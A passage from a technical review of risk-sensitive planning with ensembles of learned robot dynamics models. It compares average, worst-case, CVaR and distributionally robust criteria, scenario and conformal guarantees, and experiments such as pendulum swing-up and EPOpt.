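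Adding β standard deviations to the mean cost penalises unusually low costs as well as unusually high ones. In an ensemble of k models, a model whose cost is z standard deviations above the mean in effect gets a weight of (1 + βz)/k. If its cost is more than 1/β standard deviations below the mean, the weight is negative, and raising that model's cost improves the plan's score. This can't happen if β is at most 1/√(k−1), which is 1 for two models, 0.5 for five and 0.19 for thirty.

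Adding the variance to the mean instead causes the same problem. In an example by Majumdar and Pavone, costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 3.75, while costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 score only 3.44, even though one cost is higher and the others are unchanged. Planners still use the variance this way. *AVO* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a weighted mean and variance to the cost of plans for a robot hand that turns a screwdriver. Both come from an ensemble of networks that predict the remaining cost of the task, so they guard against errors in those predictions, not in the dynamics. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) takes the mean and variance over learned dynamics models.

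Vlastelica and colleagues apply standard deviations to the predicted states, and treat the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways. Their planner minimises

expected cost + w_A × (predicted noise) − w_E × (disagreement between networks)

The noise and disagreement terms are standard deviations, summed over the horizon. The planner avoids aleatoric uncertainty (noise). It seeks epistemic uncertainty (disagreement) because visiting unfamiliar states provides data the networks lack. A separate rule adds a large penalty if the predicted probability of breaking a safety limit is too high, whichever kind of uncertainty causes the risk.

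In the world with three bridges over lava, a planner that minimised only the expected cost kept to one route during training and learned little about the others. Adding a bonus for disagreement between models made the agent explore much more. Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same well-trained networks. Over 50 runs, the expected-cost planner reached the goal 58 per cent of the time, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. With a penalty on noise, the success rate rose to as much as 96 per cent, though very large penalties made the agent cautious and slow. The improvement comes from avoiding wind, so it isn't evidence that penalising disagreement helps.

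### The worst distribution within a set distance

Distributionally robust planning starts from a reference distribution over models, such as equal weights, and guards against every distribution close to it:

min_u max_{p ∈ P} Σ p_i J_i(u)

P is called the ambiguity set. The planner minimises expected cost if P contains only the reference distribution, and worst-case cost if P contains every distribution. It minimises CVaR if P contains all distributions whose weights are within the cap.

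Another common choice limits the relative entropy Σ p_i log(p_i/p̂_i) from the reference weights p̂ to a radius δ. If the reference weights k models equally, δ = log k allows all the weight to go to one model. That is 1.6 for five models and 3.4 for thirty. In the three-model example, a δ of 0.01 moves the plan from 1 to about 1.2, and 0.06 is enough to reach 1.5. The worst weights are again proportional to exp(θJ_i), and δ determines θ.

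*Distributionally Robust Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertain Dynamics via Relative Entropy Trust-Regions* (Abdulsamad, Dorau and colleagues, 2021) applies this limit to a continuous range of models. The reference is a Gaussian distribution over the parameters of a linear dynamics model, which the method refits along the path for nonlinear systems. The method alternates between finding the Gaussian within the limit that is worst for the current controller and improving the controller against it. A second limit keeps each change to the controller small, which prevents the large swings that can occur when a planner fully optimises against the current worst model.

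The robust controller was tested in simulation on a mass attached to a spring and on a small robot car. Under the reference distribution, an ordinary controller that minimised expected cost reached the target faster. Under its worst-case disturbance, the ordinary controller overshot the target badly, while the robust controller's path hardly changed. The ordinary controller was better only for distributions close to the reference.

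The disturbance was severe. For the mass on a spring, δ was 750 over 75 time steps, or about 10 per step. If only the mean of one parameter changes, that allows a shift of about 4.5 standard deviations at every step. The comparison also favours the robust controller, because the worst disturbance for the ordinary controller may not be the worst for the robust one. The method guards against errors in the dynamics parameters, but it lets the adversary change those parameters at each step. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't match the errors made in estimating fixed parameters.

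Other planners use ambiguity sets, or sets of possible distributions, when the distribution of the noise is unknown. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) uses samples to learn such a set for a system's deviation from its planned path, and bounds how fast the set grows. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) reports a 100 per cent success rate on five tasks. In one of them, a neural network describes the motion of a tractor with a trailer, and the guaranteed bound on the uncertainty can grow by 21 per cent at each of about 90 steps, or tens of millions of times over in total. The planner works in stages and learns a new set at the start of each one.

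### DR2-MPPI: obstacles that move unpredictably

Relative entropy limits and CVaR can only reweight models or outcomes that already have some probability. A limit on the Wasserstein distance also allows the outcomes to move. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *DR2-MPPI*, use this distance for obstacles whose movements are hard to predict. They take the robot's own dynamics as known, so the method doesn't guard against errors in a learned dynamics model. For each future step, a predictor supplies ten possible positions of each obstacle. The planner computes how far the robot would fall short of a required clearance from each position, then takes the CVaR of this shortfall at α = 0.05 (which they write as 0.95). If the true distribution of positions is within a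 distance ε of the predicted one, then

true CVaR ≤ predicted CVaR + ε/α

The correction divides by α because an adversary could leave 95 per cent of the probability in place and move the most dangerous 5 per cent by 20ε. MPPI then runs as usual, with a penalty on paths whose risk is too high. Because the correction is a simple formula, it adds almost no computing time.

Beklaryan and colleagues point out that the correction is equivalent to requiring more clearance. Their tests used the worst 5% of ten samples, which is less than one sample. The CVaR therefore reduced to the shortfall for the most dangerous predicted position, and the correction added a fixed margin.

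They ran each planner 100 times in two simulations, one with a vehicle at a roundabout and one with a small quadrotor. "Fixed margin" in the table is an older CVaR planner with the same extra clearance, and the costs cover only successful runs:

| Planner | Vehicle: collisions | Vehicle: cost | Quadrotor: collisions | Quadrotor: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPPI | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| DR2-MPPI with ε = 0 | 67 | 6.81 | 37 | 1,410 |
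| Fixed margin | 0 | 9.95 | 2 | 2,044 |
| DR2-MPPI | 0 | 7.29 | 1 | 1,721 |

The extra clearance prevented nearly all the collisions, and the older planner did almost as well with the same margin. DR2-MPPI's advantage was a lower cost at about the same level of safety. In five runs with physical quadrotors, it had no collisions, compared with three without the correction and four for ordinary MPPI. These tests didn't include the older planner with a fixed margin.

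### Choosing how cautious to be

Under CVaR, a model's weight can be at most 1/α times an equal share. With five models and α = 0.5, no model can have a weight above 40 per cent. A designer can ask whether a higher weight might be justified for any of the models. If CVaR is used to limit collisions, as in the planner by Lew and colleagues, α can be the highest acceptable probability of a collision.

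The entropic parameter θ is harder to interpret. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) therefore computes the best policies for all values of θ, so users can compare the resulting behaviour instead of parameter values. One could also derive θ from a ratio of weights. If a model that predicts a cost 100 higher than another model's should get ten times the weight, θ is log(10)/100, or about 0.023. A third option is to choose a radius δ and let the planner find θ, as *RAT iLQR* (2020) does according to Abdulsamad and colleagues.

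The radius of an ambiguity set can come from data. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives it from a bound on the learned predictor's error. Beklaryan and colleagues suggest setting the radius to the sum of two allowances, one for the small number of samples and one for the predictor's errors on new data. But in their experiments they tried a range of values and picked one that balanced safety and performance, so their results have no statistical guarantee.

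One can also choose α, θ and β by trying a range of values, but this requires results from the real system or a trusted simulator. The ensemble's own average cost can't guide the choice, because the plan with the lowest expected cost always scores best on it.

Such a test may also show that a given kind of caution does not help at any weight. In *Learning from World Feedback*, a simulated robot had to avoid moving obstacles that it could see only partly, and the planner penalised disagreement between models. The collision rate rose from 26 per cent with no penalty to 30 per cent with a weight of 1 and 34 per cent with a weight of 5. The penalty steered the robot towards places where its movement was predictable, including narrow passages near obstacles. With the same models, a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle reduced the collision rate to 1 per cent. The paper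 limits its conclusion to tasks with hidden information and abrupt costs, and recommends checking that a warning signal predicts real failures before choosing its weight.

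## What an ensemble leaves out

All the criteria so far, from the average to the maximum, use only the costs that the ensemble's models predict. If thirty models predict a cost of at most 20 for a plan, a thirty-first model trained in the same way will probably predict a similar cost, but the robot's actual cost may be different.

### How often a new model exceeds the worst-case cost

Suppose a planner fixes a plan before drawing any models, then computes its cost under k models and under one more drawn from the same source. If there are no ties, each of the k + 1 costs is equally likely to be the highest, so the last model's cost exceeds all the others with probability 1/(k + 1). That is 1/6 for five models and 1/31 for thirty. The probability may be lower if ties are possible.

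These figures are averages over all the ensembles that could be drawn, and a particular ensemble can do worse. With thirty models, there is a 4 per cent chance that more than a tenth of new models would predict a cost above the ensemble's highest. With five models, the chance is 59 per cent. The rule also limits how often a new model's cost exceeds the highest, but not by how much. In the staircase example, five models may all predict a cost of 10 for the fast route, and the next may predict 300.

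A real planner picks its plan after seeing the models, so their costs tend to be lower than those of new models. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, developed for optimisation with randomly sampled constraints, gives a bound for this case too. Recall that the worst-case problem is to minimise t subject to J_i(u) ≤ t for every model. Let d be the number of unknowns, counting t as well as the numbers in the plan. If the problem is convex, then on average

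probability that a new model's cost exceeds t ≤ d/(k + 1)

To see why, suppose we draw k + 1 models, set one aside at random and plan with the rest. The cost under the model set aside exceeds t only if leaving it out changed the solution. In a convex problem, this can be true of at most d of the k + 1 models, so the chance of having set one of them aside is at most d/(k + 1). Calafiore (2009), in *A note on the expected probability of constraint violation*, gives the exact value, which replaces d with the expected number of such models.

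The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose a plan is one steering correction u, so d is 2, and model i gives it a cost of (u − a_i)², where the a_i are random draws from a continuous distribution. The best worst-case plan lies halfway between the smallest and largest a_i. A new model's cost exceeds t if its a lies outside that range, which happens with probability 2/(k + 1). Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that the theory is exact for all "fully supported" problems, in which the number of models that determine the solution is always d. For other problems the bound is too pessimistic.

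The pendulum plan with 16 torques has 17 unknowns:

| Number of models | Plan fixed in advance | One correction (d = 2) | 16 torques (d = 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 33% | no guarantee |
| 30 | 3.2% | 6.5% | 55% |
| 340 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Thirty models therefore guarantee very little for the pendulum. Meeting a 5 per cent limit on average takes about 340 models, and being 95 per cent sure that a particular ensemble meets it takes nearly 500.

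Averaging also underestimates the chosen plan's cost. In the steering example, the averaging planner chooses the mean of the a_i. If their distribution has variance 1, the plan's predicted cost with five models is 0.8 on average, but its average cost under a new model is 1.2. With thirty models, the figures are 0.97 and 1.03.

### Getting a stronger guarantee from fewer models

MPC executes only the first planned action, and only that action affects whether the next state stays within its limits. Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013) use this in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* to replace d with at most the number of inputs, which is one for a pendulum with one motor. In their simulation of a system with two inputs, violations were allowed in 10 per cent of steps. 19 scenarios were enough, and the system broke its limits in 9.87 per cent of 10,000 steps.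 Earlier methods needed about 400 scenarios and were far more cautious than necessary, with violations in about 0.05 per cent of steps.

This result covers the next state rather than the cost of the whole plan. It also assumes that the uncertain quantities take new random values at every step. If one of them stays fixed, such as an unknown load, a violation at one step makes a violation at the next step more likely.

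A simpler option is to test the finished plan on models the planner hasn't used. The plan was fixed before it met those models, so the 1/(k + 1) rule applies again. If the plan fails and the planner searches again, the next test needs another set of new models. Otherwise the planner is in effect optimising on the test.

Testing on new models also does not require convexity, which most neural-network models lack. Without convexity, the number of models that matter can exceed d. Suppose a car should park as near as possible to an entrance, and each of five models predicts a deep pothole in a different one of the five nearest spaces. The planner picks the sixth space. All five models matter, because removing any one of them would free a nearer space, even though the plan is a single number. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) extends the theory to nonlinear systems in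 which the actions enter the dynamics linearly.

### The real system is not another sample

All these guarantees apply to a new model drawn from the same source as the ensemble. If a factory picks thirty robots at random and fits an accurate model to each, the source is the factory's output, and the guarantee covers the next robot off the line. In a bootstrap ensemble, the source is a training procedure applied to one data set. The guarantee then covers the next network trained on those data, but not the real robot, because the robot was not produced by that procedure.

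For the real robot, what matters is coverage, the extent to which some model in the ensemble behaves like the real system along the plan. Write the cost that model i predicts as

J_i(u) = J(u) + b(u) + e_i(u)

where J is the real cost, b is an error that all the models share and e_i is model i's own error. The average over the ensemble is J + b plus the average of the e_i, and the maximum is J + b plus the largest of them, so b stays in both scores. If all five models miss a staircase, the fast route looks safe under either rule.

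If the models differ enough, the highest of their predicted costs can still be at least as high as the real cost when they share a small error. Suppose the models' predicted costs for a plan are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If the real cost came from the same distribution, it would exceed the highest of five predictions 17 per cent of the time, and the highest of thirty 3 per cent of the time. If shared errors instead give the real cost a standard deviation of 2.8 around the same mean, those figures rise to about 34 and 23 per cent, so adding 25 models helps much less.

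### Why learned models err together

Members of an ensemble usually learn from the same recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published model of a four-legged robot. The data released with the model cover 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground. The robot never falls in that recording, so an ensemble trained on it would have no examples of a fall, however many networks it included.

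Singh found that disagreement between the model's five outputs correlated strongly with the actual error over 100-step rollouts (rank correlation 0.90). But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6 per cent of actual outcomes lay within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate. A planner could use such an ensemble to avoid unfamiliar states, but it couldn't treat the highest of the five predicted costs as a realistic worst case.

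The ensemble's spread is too small partly because its five outputs share most of one network and separate only at the end. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an earlier report on the same model, compares this design with five networks trained independently. For predictions one step ahead, the squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied for the shared design and 2.6 times for the independent networks. Training separate networks therefore helps a lot, but their spread is still too small. Both studies use simulated data from one robot with one gait, and this comparison uses only four separate test trajectories.

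Even separate networks can make nearly the same mistakes. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, measured the correlation between the errors of models trained with different random seeds on the best candidate plans. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, the unshared part of two such models' error ranged from 0 to 28 per cent. Combining one model from each of three training methods increased the unshared part in all six pairings of model and task, for example from 9 to 32 per cent in a task with a wall. Planning also improved in all six, though no individual gain was statistically significant.

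More variety doesn't help when all the models leave out the same variable. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three models to predict how a simulated T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it, then made the floor slippery. The typical error in the block's predicted position rose by a factor of 2.79, but disagreement between the models fell by 23 per cent. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of the slippery runs, compared with 5 per cent of normal ones. A change of lighting, which has no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13 per cent.

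To find out why, Khan and Šiljak removed the information about the block's motion. The models receive the last three camera frames, and the researchers replaced the two older ones with copies of the newest. This changed the prediction error on the slippery floor by less than 3 per cent, so the models were hardly using the block's motion. On the training floor, the block moves only while the robot pushes it, so the latest frame and the next action are almost enough to predict what follows. Training therefore did little to teach the models to use motion. On a slippery floor, the block keeps sliding after the push ends, which none of the models predicts.

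The experiment covers one task and one type of model, and the three models were trained for only about 5 per cent as many steps as the original model. However, the original model also ignored the block's motion. Khan and Šiljak note that training on floors with different friction would probably fix this error, but training would still not push models to learn about anything else that stays constant in the data.

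Disagreement can also become a poor indicator of model error as plans move away from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five models correlated with their error at 0.68 when the actions resembled those used for the task, but at 0.03 when the actions were random. This is a problem for a planner because an extensive search tends to find unusual action sequences.

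### A disagreement penalty that did not prevent collisions

*Learning from World Feedback* reports a navigation experiment in which a penalty on disagreement among the models went with more collisions. The experiment shows what can go wrong when a planner uses disagreement as a measure of danger. A simulated robot crosses an arena 10 metres square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measures distances with 32 lidar beams that reach 5 metres, but it doesn't observe how the obstacles are moving. At each step, the planner compares 50 action sequences of ten steps each. Its basic cost consists of the predicted distance to the goal and a small penalty for effort.

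To this cost the planner adds a risk term with weight λ. One option is disagreement, which the paper defines for an ensemble as the spread of the predictions of three models. The other options estimate danger more directly. Every condition used the same 200 starting situations:

| Risk term | Collisions, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between predictions | 26% | 30% | 34% |
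| Predicted lidar distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |
| Predicted time to a collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Network trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |

Across about 50,000 states that the robot visited, the models' disagreement correlated only weakly (0.11) with closeness to an obstacle. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. The paper explains that an obstacle becomes predictable once the robot has seen it. The models disagreed more in open areas, where a prediction error rarely matters. Penalizing disagreement could therefore push the robot out of open areas and towards obstacles.

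The evidence that the penalty does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. The collision rate rose from 26 to 34 per cent, or 16 more collisions in 200 episodes, and the paper reports no significance test. It also doesn't state which model made the predictions in this test. In a separate comparison of models, planning with the ensemble led to collisions in 38 per cent of episodes, which doesn't match the 26 per cent here.

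The comparison with lidar also reflects a difference in what the cost function includes, not only in how the planner handles uncertainty. The basic cost has no term for obstacles, so without a penalty the planner had no incentive to avoid them. The lidar term adds that incentive, using the obstacles' currently observed positions. The result strongly supports putting the danger itself into the cost function, however the planner handles model error.

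This experiment tested a penalty on disagreement, which can behave quite differently from a maximum over the models' costs. If two models disagree by half a metre about where the robot will end up on an empty floor, the penalty rises, but the highest predicted collision cost stays at zero because neither model predicts a collision. A maximum over costs that include collisions would therefore not push the robot out of open space in this way. It would still miss a collision that none of the models predicts.

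According to the paper, penalties on disagreement behave more sensibly in fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics.

### Calibrating predictions against real outcomes

Comparing predictions with what the real system does can reveal an error that all the models share, even when they agree. In Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor experiment, the gap between the predicted and observed next frame doubled while disagreement between the models fell. A robot can monitor this gap as it moves, but it can measure the gap for each step only after taking it.

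Conformal prediction uses such comparisons before a plan is executed. It sets a margin from errors measured on earlier cases, without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, apply it to a planner with a single model:

1. Draw 100 planning problems at random, each with its own obstacles, start and goal.
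2. For each problem, find ten plans that work according to the model, and execute them on the real system.
3. Record the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any step of any of the ten plans.
4. Sort the 100 distances. For a 90 per cent guarantee, take the 91st smallest as the margin.
5. For a new problem, enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal by this margin, then plan with the model as usual.

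The reasoning is the same as for a plan fixed in advance. The new problem's distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so it is at most the 91st smallest with a probability of at least 90 per cent. If the margin were the largest of k distances, the new distance would have a 1/(k + 1) chance of exceeding it. But here the samples are errors on the real system, so they include any errors that a set of models would share.

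Natraj and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances, using a neural network as the model. Without a margin, about 55 per cent of plans reached the goal without a collision. Adding a margin raised this to about 80 per cent at a guaranteed level of 30 per cent, and to 100 per cent at a guaranteed level of 90 per cent. But larger margins leave less free space, so the planner finds a plan for fewer problems.

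The guarantee holds on average over problems like those in the calibration set, so the success rate on a particular difficult problem may be below 90 per cent. It no longer applies if the floor becomes slippery after calibration. Strictly, it also requires finding the largest error over all plans that the model predicts will work. Testing ten plans per problem only approximates this, and the planner may later choose a plan with a larger error. Calibration also requires executing plans without a margin, and many of these may end in collisions.

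The same idea works with an ensemble. Suppose a worst-case planner solves thirty randomly chosen problems, and we record how far each real cost exceeded the predicted worst-case cost. Adding the largest of these excesses to later predictions gives a bound that the next real cost exceeds with probability at most 1/31, as long as the next problem is drawn the same way and the models and planner don't change. Unlike the scenario bound, this one doesn't get weaker as the plan gets longer. But adding the same amount to every plan's cost doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost. To change what the robot does, the correction has to vary between plans or be applied as a margin around obstacles.

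Another correction is to scale up the spread of the ensemble. Singh multiplied the predicted standard deviations by a separate factor for each prediction length, which made up part of the shortfall. This can work when the models disagree more where their errors are larger, as they did for the legged robot. On the slippery floor, disagreement moved in the opposite direction to the error, so scaling it up would have amplified a misleading signal.

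### Testing whether the models rank plans correctly

A planner has to pick the best plan, and a more accurate model doesn't always help it do that. Suppose three plans have real costs of 5, 7 and 9. If a model predicts 15, 17 and 19, every prediction is off by 10, but the planner still picks the best plan. With predictions of 6.5, 6 and 9, no error is larger than 1.5, yet the planner picks the second plan. An error that adds the same amount to every plan's cost doesn't change the choice. The most troublesome errors for an ensemble are those that all its models share and that differ from plan to plan.

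Lu and colleagues based a test on this distinction. They stopped the planner at its final round, drew 128 of its candidate plans and executed each one in the simulator from the same state. Both real and predicted costs were distances from the goal in the model's internal feature space. They then shifted and rescaled the predicted costs to fit the real ones as closely as possible. The remaining error could change the ranking of the plans.

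They also trained existing models further and checked whether planning improved. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations, but the gains in planning were very uneven. For example, prediction error fell by 23 per cent in both a block-pushing task and a cube-moving task. In the block-pushing task, the error that can change the ranking (ranking error) fell by 19 per cent, and the planner closed 57 per cent of the gap to choosing with perfect predictions. In the cube-moving task, ranking error fell by 3 per cent and the planner closed 8 per cent of the gap. Across all 18 combinations, the gain in planning correlated more strongly with the reduction in ranking error (rank correlation 0.82) than with the reduction in prediction error (0.61).

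Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, reached a similar conclusion by correcting errors artificially. They split the error in the predicted end states into a part common to all candidate plans and a part specific to each plan. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific part led to better rankings than correcting only the common part, even though more error remained. In a separate test with another model, however, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. A common error in predicted positions can matter because it has the same effect as moving the goal.

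These tests are more useful for finding a problem than for fixing it. Min and colleagues compared six training objectives in 72 runs. Some reduced the plan-specific error, but none produced a confirmed improvement when the planner acted and replanned. *Learning from World Feedback* also describes training a model directly on the ranking of plans. The model's prediction error rose from 0.037 to 0.315, and the rate of wrong rankings stayed at 94 per cent, which the paper attributes to variables that the robot can't observe. The tests also require resetting the system to exactly the same state for every candidate plan, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a physical robot.

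## Experiments that compare the average with the worst case

Few experiments give two planners the same learned models and change only the rule for scoring plans. The most direct one is the 2019 pendulum experiment by Morton and colleagues, which compares the stacked search, which looks for the lowest expected cost, with the alternating search, which plans against the current worst model. Most other comparisons test policies trained in simulators, or planners that use the worst fraction of outcomes instead of the single worst model.

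### A pendulum with up to thirty models

The task is to swing up a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, then keep it upright. The cost penalises distance from upright, speed and torque. Each trial starts from a random state and lasts 256 steps.

Morton and colleagues first trained their network on 50 trials with random torques. The pendulum rarely came near upright in those trials, so they ran 20 more with the expected-cost planner and five models, and trained the network further on the new data. The results come from 1,000 trials with fixed random seeds:

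| Models | Cost, worst-case planner | Cost, average planner | Time vertical, worst-case | Time vertical, average | Falls per trial, worst-case | Falls per trial, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 370.7 | – | 63.2% | – | 0.353 |
| 5 | 307.5 | 285.7 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 0.312 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 291.9 | 274.3 | 73.3% | 74.8% | 0.218 | 0.063 |
| 30 | 251.6 | 270.9 | 77.1% | 74.8% | 0.061 | 0.055 |

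"Vertical" means within 22.5 degrees of upright. A fall means leaving that range after more than 20 steps inside it, so a pendulum that never gets upright is never counted as falling.

With five models, the average-cost planner had a 7 per cent lower cost than the worst-case planner and about a third as many falls. With thirty models, the worst-case planner had a 7 per cent lower cost but still fell slightly more often. Morton and colleagues conclude that the average is preferable when the number of models has to stay small, and that worst-case planning with thirty models gives the lowest cost.

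The table has no error bars. If each setting had 1,000 trials, the last row corresponds to 61 and 55 falls, a difference that chance could easily produce. The difference with five models, 312 falls versus 111, is far too large for chance to explain. Whether chance could explain the differences in cost depends on how much cost varied between trials. With thirty models, the gap of 19.3 would be about two standard errors if the trials were independent and their costs had a standard deviation of 216. Using the same seeds for both planners would probably make the comparison more precise.

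Another weakness, which more trials would not fix, is that all the sampled models appear to come from one trained network. With a second network, trained on the same data from a different random start, the crossover might be at ten models or at a hundred. The pendulum is also a very small system, with one motor and a state of two numbers. The planners controlled the same pendulum that had produced the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well either rule works when the system changes.

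### Why the order might reverse

Morton and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so what follows is inference.

One possible reason is that the worst-case rule depends on the ensemble's coverage, which tends to improve as the ensemble grows. Extra models help the average less once it has settled. This fits the table, where going from ten models to thirty lowered the average planner's cost by 3.4 and the worst-case planner's by 40.3.

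The worst-case planner may also have been more forceful. A model that predicts high costs for this task may well be one in which the pendulum is hard to lift, so planning for the worst case can require a more vigorous swing. With thirty models, the worst-case planner kept the pendulum vertical for about six more steps per trial. The pendulum didn't fall less often, so the planner probably gained those steps by getting it up sooner.

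The falls with few models may have a different cause. When the planner draws a fresh set of five models at every time step, the worst one may differ a lot from one step to the next, and the resulting changes in torque could topple a balanced pendulum. The pendulum did fall almost as often under the worst-case planner with five models as under the planner with a single model (0.312 and 0.353 times per trial).

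The maximum varies less with a larger ensemble. For independent normal draws with standard deviation 1, the standard deviation of the maximum falls from about 0.67 with five draws to 0.5 with thirty. The standard deviation of the average falls more, from 0.45 to 0.18. Reduced variation could therefore explain why the worst-case planner improved, but not why it overtook the average-cost planner.

The extra training data probably helped the average planner. An average planner with five models collected the data, so the network should be most accurate in the states that such a planner visits. This may explain part of the average planner's lead with five models, but it can't explain why that planner lost with thirty, where the same data should still have favoured it.

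The experiment changes both the objective and the search procedure. The alternating search can miss the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, and nobody knows how often it did so on the pendulum. Scoring the same random action sequences by their average and maximum cost across the models would separate the effect of the objective from that of the search.

### Nine control tasks with three simulators each

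The 2019 experiments by Mankowitz and colleagues use policies rather than planners. A policy is a function, here a neural network, that gives an action for every state. All the optimisation happens in training, so the robot doesn't search for a plan while it acts.

During training, a second network estimates the long-run return (the sum of rewards) from each state and action. A high return corresponds to a low cost. All three agents act in the same ordinary simulator. At every learning update, however, the "robust" agent computes the next state in three simulators that differ in one physical quantity, such as pole length, and learns from the lowest of the three estimated returns. The "soft-robust" agent learns from their average, and the third agent uses only the ordinary simulator.

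Mankowitz and colleagues trained each agent five times on nine tasks, for 30,000 episodes per run, and tested it on three new values of the physical quantity. The robust agent beat the ordinary one on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one on every task except half-cheetah running, but it didn't outperform the robust agent. In a longer series of tests on pole balancing and pendulum swing-up, the soft-robust agent's performance declined as the change in the physical quantity grew, while the robust agent's held up better. Both did about as well as the ordinary agent when the quantity hadn't changed.

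The choice of tests favoured training on the worst case, though. The pendulum agents trained with balls of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 kg, then were tested with balls of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 kg. If a heavier ball is always harder to swing up, the robust agent learns almost entirely from the 1.2 kg simulator, which is the closest to the tests. The soft-robust agent gives that simulator a weighting of only one third. By the values in the paper's appendix, 24 of the 27 tests across the nine tasks lay outside the training range, and within each task those tests all lay on the same side of it. Tests on both sides of the range would have been fairer.

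Extrapolation can't be the whole explanation, because the soft-robust agent's performance on the pole-balancing task declined without it. In the longer series for that task, the appendix lists lengths from 0.5 to 1.9 metres, within the training range of 0.5 to 2.1 metres.

Neither agent's objective matches the expected or worst-case cost over an ensemble, because both agents combine the simulators again at each step. The soft-robust agent's average therefore resembles the TS1 rule of PETS, which can badly underestimate the cost of an error that persists across steps. A policy trained on average returns over whole episodes, with one simulator per episode, might have done better.

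Mankowitz and colleagues tried something closer to this on two tasks. They ran three copies of the ordinary agent, each in its own simulator, and averaged their learning errors, a method known as domain randomisation. This method did significantly worse than both the robust and the soft-robust agent. Since the soft-robust agent also averages over the same three simulators, the way of averaging clearly affects the results, which makes it harder to credit the robust agent's success to the worst-case rule alone. Extra data doesn't explain that success either, since training the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes didn't help.

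Performance also depended on the choice of simulators. On the pendulum, it improved when the third simulator's value moved from 1.2 towards the test values of 1.5 to 1.7. On the pole task, the test poles were 2.0 to 2.3 metres long. When the longest training pole was 3.5 metres, the robust agent was preparing for a pole much longer than any in the tests, and it performed worse, though it still beat the ordinary agent.

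### EPOpt: training on the worst tenth

A method from 2016 shows what happens between the two extremes. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained policies for a one-legged hopper and a half-cheetah in simulators with random physical properties. For the hopper, these were the mass of its torso, the friction of the ground, and the damping and inertia of its joints. Each training round has four steps:

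1. Draw 240 simulators from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each.
3. Keep the fraction ε of runs with the lowest return.
4. Update the policy using only those runs.

The method maximises the average return when ε = 1, and approximately maximises the average over the worst cases when ε is smaller. Expressed as a cost, the latter objective is CVaR. Each simulator is used for one whole run, so its physical properties stay fixed throughout, unlike in the experiments with three simulators. But with only one run per simulator, a run can also fall in the worst fraction because of an unlucky start.

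Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the hopper on a grid of physical properties. The table gives returns, so higher is better:

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
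| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |
| One simulator with typical values | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |

Most of the gain in mean return came from using many simulators rather than one. Focusing on the worst tenth of runs then more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered both the mean and the median by 5 per cent. Focusing on the worst twentieth lowered the mean by another 6 per cent and the 10th percentile by 8 per cent, and hardly raised the 5th percentile, probably because it leaves only 12 runs for each update, compared with one for the strict worst case.

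Training also became unstable if ε was small from the start. A policy that learns only from its worst runs sees few examples of success. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and switched to the smaller ε for the last 100.

The reported mean of 3,224 for ε = 1 is hard to reconcile with the paper's percentiles. Given those percentiles, the best tenth of runs would have to average more than 5,100 to produce that mean, yet the 90th percentile is 3,604. The true loss in mean return from using the worst tenth may therefore be less than 5 per cent, or zero. The grid also somewhat favours caution, because it contains more extreme combinations than the bell-shaped distribution used for training.

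A separate test varied the hopper's torso mass, which had been fixed at 6 in all the training simulators while the other three properties varied. The policy trained on the worst tenth still worked over a broad range of torso masses, though not as broad as when training had varied the mass too. An ensemble can therefore protect against some errors that all its models share, presumably when those errors disturb the robot in much the same way as the variations it trained on.

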